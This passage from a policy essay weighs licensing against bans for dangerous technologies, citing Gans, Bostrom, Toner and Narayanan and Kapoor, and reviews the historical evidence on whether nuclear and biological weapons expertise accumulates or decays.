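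In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption, that people discover a technology's harm only by using it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is harmful. If half the economy uses it and nothing goes wrong, the chance falls to a third. If the whole economy uses it safely, the chance falls to zero, and if nobody uses it, the chance stays at 50 percent. On this assumption, licensing limited use would provide information about the risk that a ban would not. Which assumption is better depends on the technology. Animal tests can show that a chemical is poisonous, but the effects of chatbots on schoolchildren may appear only once schools use them.

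Gans compares four policies for an economy with two competing technologies, one known to be harmful and the other possibly harmful. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the harmful version they already have. A ban on use does better but blocks later versions whose benefits might outweigh the harm. A tax does at least as well as a ban on use, since it lets people use the technology when it is worth the damage. Legal liability, which makes people pay after harm occurs, does at least as well as the tax.

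Liability works better than a tax on the technology known to be harmful because it also covers dangers that nobody has confirmed. The tax pushes people towards the untested technology without giving them a reason to worry about its dangers. Liability makes them pay for any harm it causes, so they have to think about those dangers before they choose.

This ranking depends on the size of the harm. Gans assumes that the harm exceeds the benefit of an early version of the technology but not the benefit of an improved one. If the harm exceeds even the improved version's benefit, nobody should use a technology known to be harmful, and he accepts that the case for prohibition is then stronger.

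Liability also requires someone who can pay. A company worth $10 billion might have a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected payment is at most $10 million. It would go ahead for a profit of $20 million. Gans allows for such limits on payment and still finds liability no worse than a tax, but only within the modest range of harms he considers. Liability also can't work after a disaster that kills everyone, because there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

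Governments can weaken liability further, as the United States did with nuclear power. Hughes criticises the 1950s law that provided half a billion dollars of public insurance against nuclear accidents without ensuring that plants could manage their waste safely. He would instead tax companies to fund safety research. The economic case for licensing is strongest where the damage would bankrupt those responsible but society would survive and could use what it learned. If the damage would be worse than that, Gans's reasoning favours a ban.

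### Friendly regulators and profitable cheating

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies know their technology best, so officials depend on them for information, and companies care more about each rule than the public does. Hughes cites the Codex Alimentarius, a United Nations body that sets voluntary food standards. Campaigners complain that it consults corporate spokesmen far more than public health advocates.

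Capture is a risk with bans too, since lobbyists also influence the legislators considering them. But licensing gives lobbyists more chances, because they can lobby over every permit and every revision. Publicity is a partial remedy. Judicial Watch, an American campaign group, used a freedom of information request to obtain the germ programme's reports to Congress, which let outsiders count the losses and releases.

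Even an honest regulator may face companies that treat fines as a business cost. If breaking a rule earns a company $100 million and carries a one in five chance of a $200 million fine, the company expects to pay $40 million and comes out ahead on average. Revoking its license is a bigger threat because that can close the business. But the company's managers will know that a government may not dare to close a company on which hospitals or the army depend.

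Requiring permission in advance works better than punishing companies afterwards when the regulator controls something the company needs. The Dutch manufacturer ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China because it lacks an export licence. Each machine is huge and has few possible buyers, so it would be difficult to sell one secretly.

### When one failure is enough

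Reynolds's demand for perfection also applies to his own proposal, since even a licensing system that stops nearly all dangerous work lets some through. He can accept this because he expects the law-abiding world to have countermeasures. But if those countermeasures fail, licensing has the same problem as a ban and leaves more people doing the work.

The germ programme shows how much risk can remain under rules that mostly work. Nobody fell ill from the 193 releases in 2018. But if one release in 10,000 started a pandemic, that many releases every year would mean roughly a 2 percent annual chance of a pandemic, even if nearly every laboratory followed the rules. To tighten the rules before a disaster, regulators would have to act on near misses and scenarios, and companies would dispute both.

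Hughes concludes that the rules must be in place before the threat emerges. He wants international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by sanctions and, if necessary, military force. The inspections would have to be more intrusive than those for nuclear power, because dangerous biological work needs only a small room and AI research may have no recognisable site. He expects some defenders of science to see little difference between this and a ban. He also admits that powerful global agencies may sound as unrealistic as giving up the technology. Licensing is easier for governments than a ban only while they can tolerate some failures.

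An easier approach is to license the equipment. Hughes reports that the Harvard biologist George Church proposed this for machines that assemble DNA to order. Manufacturers would fit the machines with electronic locators, program them to block dangerous sequences and sell them only to approved laboratories. An international authority would keep a register. As long as people could not build the machines themselves, regulators could watch a limited number of machines instead of every biologist.

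## The claim that law cannot stop dangerous expertise from accumulating

The third camp expects controls like Church's register of DNA machines to work only for a while, because people keep learning and sharing what they learn. Its members have no founding text, but their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Causing mass harm takes expertise.
2. People keep adding to that expertise and passing it on, and no law can stop all of them.
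3. Nobody can make them unlearn it.
4. As expertise grows, the task becomes easier, so more people can do it.
5. Among enough people, someone will cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.
6. Law can therefore delay a catastrophe but cannot prevent one.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people may lack the materials rather than the expertise. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. The argument is stronger for technologies that need only ordinary materials.

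### Three versions of the claim

People who say that law cannot stop expertise from accumulating may mean one of three things, and only one of them is an argument against licensing alone.

The claim may be that expertise leaks across borders. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom writes that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them, so even perfect American secrecy would have gained little time. American agencies later failed to keep strong encryption from spreading. Leakage is as much an objection to national licensing as to a national ban, since neither binds foreigners.

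People who make this claim may instead mean that permitted work keeps adding to expertise. Licensed laboratories train newcomers, publish results and improve their tools, so each year of legal work can leave more people able to do something dangerous. Prohibitionists use this argument themselves, since it counts against licensing and, more weakly, against a ban with exceptions, but not against a complete ban.

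The claim may also mean that nobody can unlearn a discovery. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once someone has drawn a black ball, the fact that it cannot be put back counts equally against bans and licences. Before then, it favours a ban, because only preventing the discovery avoids the problem. Irreversibility is also truer of explicit knowledge, which can be written down, than of tacit knowledge, which can fade.

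Kurzweil relies mainly on leakage when he warns that bans would leave terrorists with all the expertise. But he does not reject every ban. In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he accepts some relinquishment and writes that he and Joy differ over how broad it should be. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recommends ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Terrorists who ignored a ban would presumably ignore those too, so leakage alone cannot show that oversight is better than a ban. To show that, Kurzweil also needs his argument that researchers working legally would build defences.

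### Forbidding the discovery

If nobody can unlearn a dangerous discovery, lawmakers could try to stop it from being made, as Joy wanted. Bostrom tests this idea with an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom supposes that Szilard also realised that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

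Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. If he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, universities would have to close their physics departments, and the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why. Some would work out the answer, and a few of those would tell colleagues to impress them or publish it in protest. Foreign scientists would eventually make the discovery anyway.

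Such a secret is even harder to keep when many people know it. If *n* people each have an independent chance *q* of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1,000 physicists who each have a 1 in 500 chance, there is about an 86 percent chance that the secret gets out.

Bostrom concludes that halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he supports giving up some narrow lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let people make bomb material with less energy and in smaller plants. Laser enrichment is well suited to an early ban because the danger is easy to foresee and can be explained without revealing how to build the equipment.

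Other cases face Collingridge's problem, since nobody can see the colour of a ball before drawing it. Bostrom answers that the balls may have different textures that hint at their colour. An early ban therefore makes most sense when experts can recognise a dangerous line of research before they know how to complete it.

### Watching everyone

Another response is to let people learn but stop them from acting on what they learn. Bostrom considers this in connection with his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output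 lasting more than a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes. No global authority can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

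Bostrom divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Intensive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a hugely destructive technology | A nuclear first strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
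| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, but it has a hidden catastrophic flaw | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

The claim about expertise mainly concerns type 1. How easy causing destruction must become before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five people with moderate skill needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

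Bostrom examines four general remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, intensive policing and global governance. He expects little from changing motives, since even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Depending on the technology, devastating civilisation might take thousands of attackers or just one, and halving the number of willing attackers helps only if too few remain to do it.

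That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software flags suspicious activity and sends the recording to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output.

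He does not endorse the system. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion, and people with unpopular beliefs would be unable to hide from it. A bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for a clear threat, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges that this would make tyranny easier.

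Surveillance targets actions, so it could work even if expertise spread everywhere. But it would have to be nearly perfect. If one release of a germ could kill billions, Bostrom writes, no country could be allowed to opt out. His plan therefore needs at least as much international agreement as a ban, and far more intrusion into people's lives. He also suggests milder steps that are forms of licensing, such as background checks for some laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else.

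### Preparing for the harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to rely less on restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, much as electricity did. They oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as requiring licences to build it or banning the release of models that anyone can download.

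Narayanan and Kapoor say such policies are infeasible to enforce because many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, the cost of training keeps falling, and malicious people can ignore licensing rules. They also think these policies create new dangers. If many products depended on one company's model, a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the restrictions failed, a society that had counted on them would have few other defences.

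Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI, all of which they say would be useful however AI develops. But they also favour open models and more competition, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who expects superintelligence soon therefore has good reason to reject those two policies.

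Others want society to build resilience as well as restrict technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems people develop becomes less feasible as developers multiply, but it calls adaptation a complement to such controls. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise proposes supplementing export controls and ethical pledges with AI that learns what normal activity looks like and flags threats such as phishing emails and malicious DNA designs.

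Resilience has a track record in computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet. Companies responded with safer software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them effectively because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could upset this balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

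For biology, the resilience camp recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures are also restrictions, but on materials instead of AI models. The camp still relies on law, but applies it to the later steps of an attack, when a person who has learned what to do still needs supplies and equipment.

Resilience also depends on surviving the first attack. Software companies can repair a flaw after an attack, but a city can't recover that way from a nuclear explosion, and Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against one. Governments also tend to neglect preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is partly because preparation requires money and the cooperation of many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

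### When a ban makes things worse

The resilience camp and the critics of Joy both worry that a ban could increase the danger by leading people to work in secret. Merkle goes further and treats any imperfect ban as useless.

A simple illustration, not taken from any of these writers, shows why that claim is too strong. Suppose a ban would leave a fraction *f* of the work allowed under licensing to continue in secret, and that secret work is *k* times as risky per unit as licensed work. If the total risk under licensing is 1, the total risk under the ban is *f* × *k*, so the ban lowers the risk only when *f* × *k* is below 1.

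If *f*, the share of the work that continues in secret, is 0.001, which matches Yudkowsky and Soares's guess of 99.9 percent, the ban backfires only if hidden work is more than 1,000 times as risky. At Merkle's 99.99 percent, the threshold rises to 10,000 times. If *f* is 0.2, it falls to five times.

Hidden work could easily be that much riskier, because it has no inspectors and some of the people doing it may want a disaster. However, those people would not apply for a licence either. If a fraction *h* of the work would stay hidden under licensing, the total risk of licensing is 1 + *h* × *k*, and the ban is safer when (*f* − *h*) × *k* is below 1. If *f* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.15, hidden work must be over 20 times as risky to make the ban more dangerous than licensing, because most of the hidden work would have happened under licensing too.

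This makes the terrorist example a weaker argument against bans than Kurzweil and Merkle suppose. The case against a ban depends mostly on how many otherwise law-abiding researchers it would push into hiding, and how careless they would become there. The illustration leaves out the defences that legal researchers might build, which would favour licensing, and the expertise they would pass on, which would favour the ban.

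Even a ban that works well at first can weaken as expertise spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why by distinguishing between restricting the most advanced AI and restricting a fixed level of ability. The most advanced AI at any time keeps getting more expensive to build, so regulators can watch the few organisations that can afford it. But once someone has reached a particular level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen has to restrict that fixed level of ability permanently.

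Toner asks readers to imagine that engineers kept finding ways to build a nuclear weapon with less uranium. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

In the illustration above, this would raise *f*, since small projects are easier to hide than large ones. If *f* began at 0.001 and doubled every year, it would reach 0.256 after eight years. The ban would then backfire if hidden work were about four times as risky as licensed work, compared with 1,000 times at the start. The doubling rate is invented. Licensed work would also grow as costs fell, so *f* would rise only if hidden work grew faster. A ban on publishing better methods could slow the rise.

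### The value of delay

Someone who accepts that law can only delay a catastrophe may still want the delay. Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the order matters, and protective technologies should ideally come before the dangers they protect against. He would therefore slow dangerous research and speed up protective research, an approach he calls differential technological development.

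The same point applies to the scientist who says somebody else will make a discovery anyway. Bostrom replies that if the scientist's work made no difference to when the discovery happened, it would be a waste of time and money. If it brings the date forward, even by a month, that could matter when each month without a defence carries a significant risk.

Suppose a dangerous tool is about to become widely available and a vaccine will be ready in two years. Each month the tool is available before the vaccine is ready carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the tool spreads immediately, the total chance is about 21 percent. If a law keeps the tool from spreading for one year, the chance falls to about 11 percent. But if work on the vaccine also stops for that year, the law only delays the 21 percent risk, because the tool will still be available for two years before the vaccine is ready.

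Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She wants governments to use it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help power companies strengthen their computer systems. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer and better forecasts that let this work start sooner. She warns that the plan might fail if AI advances very fast, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI that escapes human control.

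The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and how quickly a defence can be prepared. In 2025 Toner described a lag of months or years before openly available models match the best private ones. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put it at a few months at most. A software company might repair many flaws in that time, but a government could hardly develop and stockpile a new vaccine. For dangers with no workable defence, delay can only postpone the harm, though Bostrom notes that many people would still prefer the delay.

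## Whether weapons know-how accumulates or decays

The claim that law cannot stop dangerous expertise from accumulating depends on the assumption that such expertise only grows. The history of nuclear weapons is the best record for checking this, because governments have been trying to build them since 1942 and historians know a fair amount about how long each attempt took and what delayed it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

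By 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried that an unidentified "Nth country" would join them. That spring the Livermore laboratory in California, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, began a secret experiment to see how far an outsider could get toward a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes the experiment from heavily censored reports.

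Livermore gave the job to David Pipkorn and David Dobson, physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left for other work at the laboratory. They had to design a weapon that would give a small country more influence abroad. They could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified help, but no secret information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

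The work took about three years part-time, instead of the year the laboratory had expected, and the final design existed only on paper. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told the physicists that a bomb built to their design would have had a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Secrecy about the design was therefore a weak barrier by the 1960s. The Atomic Energy Act made the physicists' report secret, but not the published papers they had learned from. Officials still consider the choice of papers sensitive and removed the bibliography from the version they released.

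Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, doubted that any three physicists could have done as well as the students did. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not.

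The physicists never built anything. An appendix to their report estimated that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people. Frank thought that even someone who stole the blueprints would learn only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on. The experiment is good evidence that explicit knowledge spreads, but it provides little evidence about tacit knowledge.

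### Machines that states can build alone

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the nuclear material, so the most important expertise may be knowing how to make that material. Many states have used gas centrifuges, machines that separate the kind of uranium needed for weapons from the rest. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with declassified American and British studies. He argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts.

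Lack of access to technology once held countries back, but Kemp finds that it stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his conclusion that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. Many or most of today's developing countries could arguably find the same staff and resources.

Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for a bomb has barely changed, while states' general abilities have steadily grown. A country with better engineers and factories is closer to a bomb even if nobody there has ever worked on one. A ban on weapons research would not affect this kind of accumulation. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want weapons.

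A country that can build a centrifuge still has to learn to run it reliably. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of their centrifuges kept disintegrating because of how technicians handled the parts during assembly. The Iranians discovered this by trial and error, losing a number of machines and probably weeks of work. The written information was not enough, but the missing skill caused only a short delay.

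### What designers learn on the job

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi make the best-known case that weapons expertise can decay. They argue that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge, drawing on the history of the first bomb, interviews with American weapons designers, and the record of later programmes.

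The first atomic bomb proved much harder to build than its physicists expected. MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines* that J. Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945, Los Alamos, the laboratory he directed to design the bomb, had a technical staff of around 3,000. Most of them arrived after the basic physics was largely in place, and much of their work was practical engineering.

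The interviews suggest that designers still needed practical experience decades later, even with powerful computers and the results of hundreds of tests. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of everything his colleagues knew, but gave up.

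Very few people had this training. One interviewee put the number of good American designers at about 50 in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976. Another counted about 70.

Manufacturing also depended on experience. Specifications were never complete, so production workers learned to work out the missing details themselves. They inevitably nicked or scratched some parts, and testing or discarding every damaged one would have been too expensive, so factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers judged whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

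The designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, because they were resisting a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs were at risk. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but add that the few laboratory staff who supported a ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. A more serious limitation is that nearly all these designers had worked on sophisticated weapons that left little room for error, and a cruder bomb would require less judgment.

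### Copying a bomb that works

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should be able to build one much faster than the inventors did. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show no such advantage:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier bomb to copy |
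| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Little from Soviet designers |

The leader of the Soviet design team first asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists repeated the Americans' calculations and experiments even though they had a description to work from. The British hoped their Los Alamos veterans could spare them most of the work. They first planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting its industrial workers.

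Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China but still needed several years to master part of it. An American official said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Even access to another laboratory's secrets did not guarantee success. When the United States founded Livermore in 1952, cleared staff could consult everything Los Alamos had written down. Livermore's first two bombs still failed, one so badly that it left its test tower standing. But Livermore was trying something new, so its failures are better evidence about the difficulty of innovation than of copying.

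These timelines are hard to interpret because every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi say nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in money and urgency.

Some of the historical evidence also weakens their argument. The first test in every foreign programme they studied seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the necessary skill were nearly impossible to acquire without a teacher. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them did it faster. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for a country's first weapon.

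### Why later projects ran slower

The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that nuclear weapons projects have become slower, whereas they should have become faster if expertise had accumulated and nothing else had changed. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts 17 projects that a country's leaders had firmly committed to. A review of his research from ISSF, an academic forum on international security, divides the projects at 1970. All seven that began earlier succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded when Hymans wrote in 2013, after about 17 years on average, and Iran's outcome was still uncertain.

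Hymans mainly blames management. Most of the early projects were in countries whose institutions discouraged politicians from interfering in technical decisions, while many later ones were in countries where a ruler could overrule scientists and promote flatterers.

He tests this explanation on China, an exception. The country was poor, isolated and in turmoil, but the general in charge of its bomb project protected his experts, and they succeeded in nine years. China's nuclear submarine project lacked such protection, so Mao's Cultural Revolution disrupted it, and scientists ended up working on farms.

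Money does not explain the pattern, since the countries that failed were richer per person, on average, than those that succeeded. Hymans also gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty only limited credit, because its inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun well before then. The treaty could still have contributed by persuading well-run countries not to try, which would have left mostly badly run countries making attempts.

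Hymans's figures show that ambitious governments often failed to use available knowledge, not that humanity forgot how to build bombs. This is compatible with Kemp's findings, which concern whether a country could build a particular machine. A country might have the engineers to do that and still have a government that cannot keep thousands of specialists working together for years, which is the problem Hymans examines.

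### Buying the missing skill

A government that lacks skilled people might try to buy equipment that replaces their work, or hire experts from abroad. Libya tried to buy the equipment from A.Q. Khan, who had worked for the European enrichment company Urenco before joining Pakistan's nuclear programme. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons.

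Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the system Khan sold it. The country had already bought advanced Western weapons that its armed forces could not operate, and it would have depended on Khan for every skill the system required. Khan might even have sold Libya defective machines without anyone there noticing. The argument is plausible, but Dennis gives no direct evidence about what Libya's engineers could do. Libya gave up the project in 2003, so nobody found out whether they would have learned to use the system.

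States have hired foreign weapons experts less often than governments feared. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded peaceful work for weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. Carrigan reports that the expected exodus to hostile states never happened, although many scientists moved to the West. States that succeeded in building nuclear weapons have almost always relied on their own citizens, often after sending some abroad for civilian training.

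One exception is Iran, which, according to Dennis, appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach a specialised skill. A single teacher can matter a great deal if he knows what local engineers cannot work out, and a ban on selling equipment would not stop him from travelling.

### Skill that moves into machines

Tacit knowledge can become unnecessary when someone builds it into a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician who had learned to make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and a newcomer only has to learn to operate it.

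Bomb programmes benefit from the same process. During the war, a group of women at Los Alamos spent weeks doing calculations on hand-operated machines. By the mid-1990s, anyone could buy a cheap computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories used in the early 1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore warn that the early programmes may be a poor guide to the future.

Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s suggests that buying equipment is not enough to build a weapon. Iraq had a relatively large technical workforce and plenty of computing power. It searched the scientific literature thoroughly and bought useful machines from companies in Western countries and Japan. Hymans reports that it spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade but had produced no highly enriched uranium by the 1991 Gulf War.

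Iraq's program failed because export controls blocked some purchases, the leadership mistreated its scientists, and the program relied partly on an inefficient enrichment method from the 1940s. Modern equipment did not make up for these problems, but Iraq might have done better with the same equipment under competent managers.

### Germs and nerve gas

Biological weapons need no enriched uranium, so expertise should matter more in making them than in making nuclear weapons. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed scientists who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She argues that success depended on teams that could learn from experience and share what they knew, and that germs and written instructions were not enough. The Soviet programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and its secrecy made such sharing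 harder. Her argument resembles Hymans's finding about nuclear weapons. However, biologists now have much better tools than those programmes did.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, a private group with ample money and science graduates among its members, failed with germ weapons but partly succeeded with gas. As far as anyone knows, its attempts to spread germs killed nobody, but in 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. This record does not prove that terrorists cannot make such weapons, though some people cite it as proof, and one group is too few to show how often others would fail.

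Hymans documents states' failed projects and thinks they should make people sceptical that terrorists could easily build a nuclear bomb. But Selden, the Nth Country physicist, thought it possible for a group with great technical skill and a lot of resources. The two views are compatible, since few groups have both the skill and the resources.

### Uninvention

Even if tacit knowledge is only part of what a programme needs, losing it could make a weapon harder to build again. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stops and nobody trains new designers, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. People would still have the physics and the old reports, but they would have to recover the skills by practice, and building a bomb would again require some invention.

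This supports the prohibitionists' argument that a ban would shrink the supply of experts over time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the idea of uninvention by treating a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs, all of which a government would have to take apart for disarmament to last. Scientists who retired could be replaced if their laboratories and budgets survived.

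American laboratories have faced a milder version of the problem since they stopped nuclear tests in the 1990s. Gusterson (2005) describes veterans using computer simulations to try to train newcomers to maintain weapons they cannot test. Even a new glue in an ageing weapon can frighten design teams, who cannot be sure the weapon will still work. These laboratories still have money, records and experienced staff, so a country that closed its laboratories would presumably lose skills faster.

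Uninvention would probably not last if a capable state wanted the weapon back. The Soviet Union and Britain each had to reinvent much of the wartime work, which took them four or five years. A state restarting today would have better records and computers, although it might lack the urgency of the early Cold War. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Without that knowledge, a programme is more likely to fail early, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond.

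### Counting the experts

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how quickly expertise might fade. Next year's number of experts equals this year's number, minus those who leave, plus those whom someone trains or recruits:

*E*<sub>next</sub> = *E* − *dE* + *r*

Here *E* is the number of experts, *d* is the share who leave each year and *r* is the number of recruits. Suppose there are 1,000 experts, 5 percent leave each year and nobody replaces them. Half would remain after about 13.5 years and a tenth after about 45.

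The number of experts depends heavily on recruitment. With 50 recruits a year, it would stay at 1,000. With 20, it would fall towards 400 and level off there, because the 5 percent lost each year would then equal the 20 who join. A ban that drives off most newcomers would therefore shrink the field without emptying it. If a weapon needed only 100 experts, even a very successful ban might leave enough.

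The long apprenticeship also makes it harder for a country to change its mind. If it starts recruiting again after 13.5 years and training takes ten years, only about 300 of the original experts will remain when the first recruits are ready. If it waits another generation, there might be nobody left to teach them.

In the model, all experts are interchangeable and equally likely to leave, but real experts age, and a few may have knowledge that nobody else has. If a field stopped recruiting, nearly all its experts would be gone within a working lifetime. Former experts might also remember useful knowledge for decades after they leave.

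Its largest omission is what remains when experts leave, especially written records and better tools. Suppose a project needs 100 experts today, so 1,000 experts could staff ten projects. If half the experts leave over 13.5 years but new tools halve the number each project needs, the remaining 500 could still staff ten. If the tools improve faster than that, the danger grows even though there are fewer experts.

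### What lasts and what fades

Published science and designs accumulate, and so does the skill that companies build into machines and programs. Industrial ability also tends to grow as countries develop, and no weapons law is likely to stop it. The claim that law cannot prevent accumulation is largely right for these kinds of expertise.

The judgment of experienced designers and the habits of a production team fade when people stop practising. An organisation that can coordinate thousands of specialists may disappear even sooner, because a bad ruler can wreck it while every expert is still alive. A law that ends training and closes laboratories can speed up this loss.

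How much protection the loss of expertise gives depends on the weapon. A nuclear bomb still requires scarce material and a large organisation, so losing a generation of experts could delay one by years. Such a loss would do much less to delay a weapon that a few people could make with ordinary equipment. The protection would shrink further if novices could get an expert's help without meeting one, as AI systems might allow.

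## Whether permitted civilian and defensive work builds weapons expertise

Closing laboratories can make weapons expertise fade, but licensing lets them stay open and lets people keep practising. Supporters of a ban can therefore object that licensing produces the experts it is meant to control. Nuclear power is a good test of this objection because governments have deliberately spread the technology since the 1950s.

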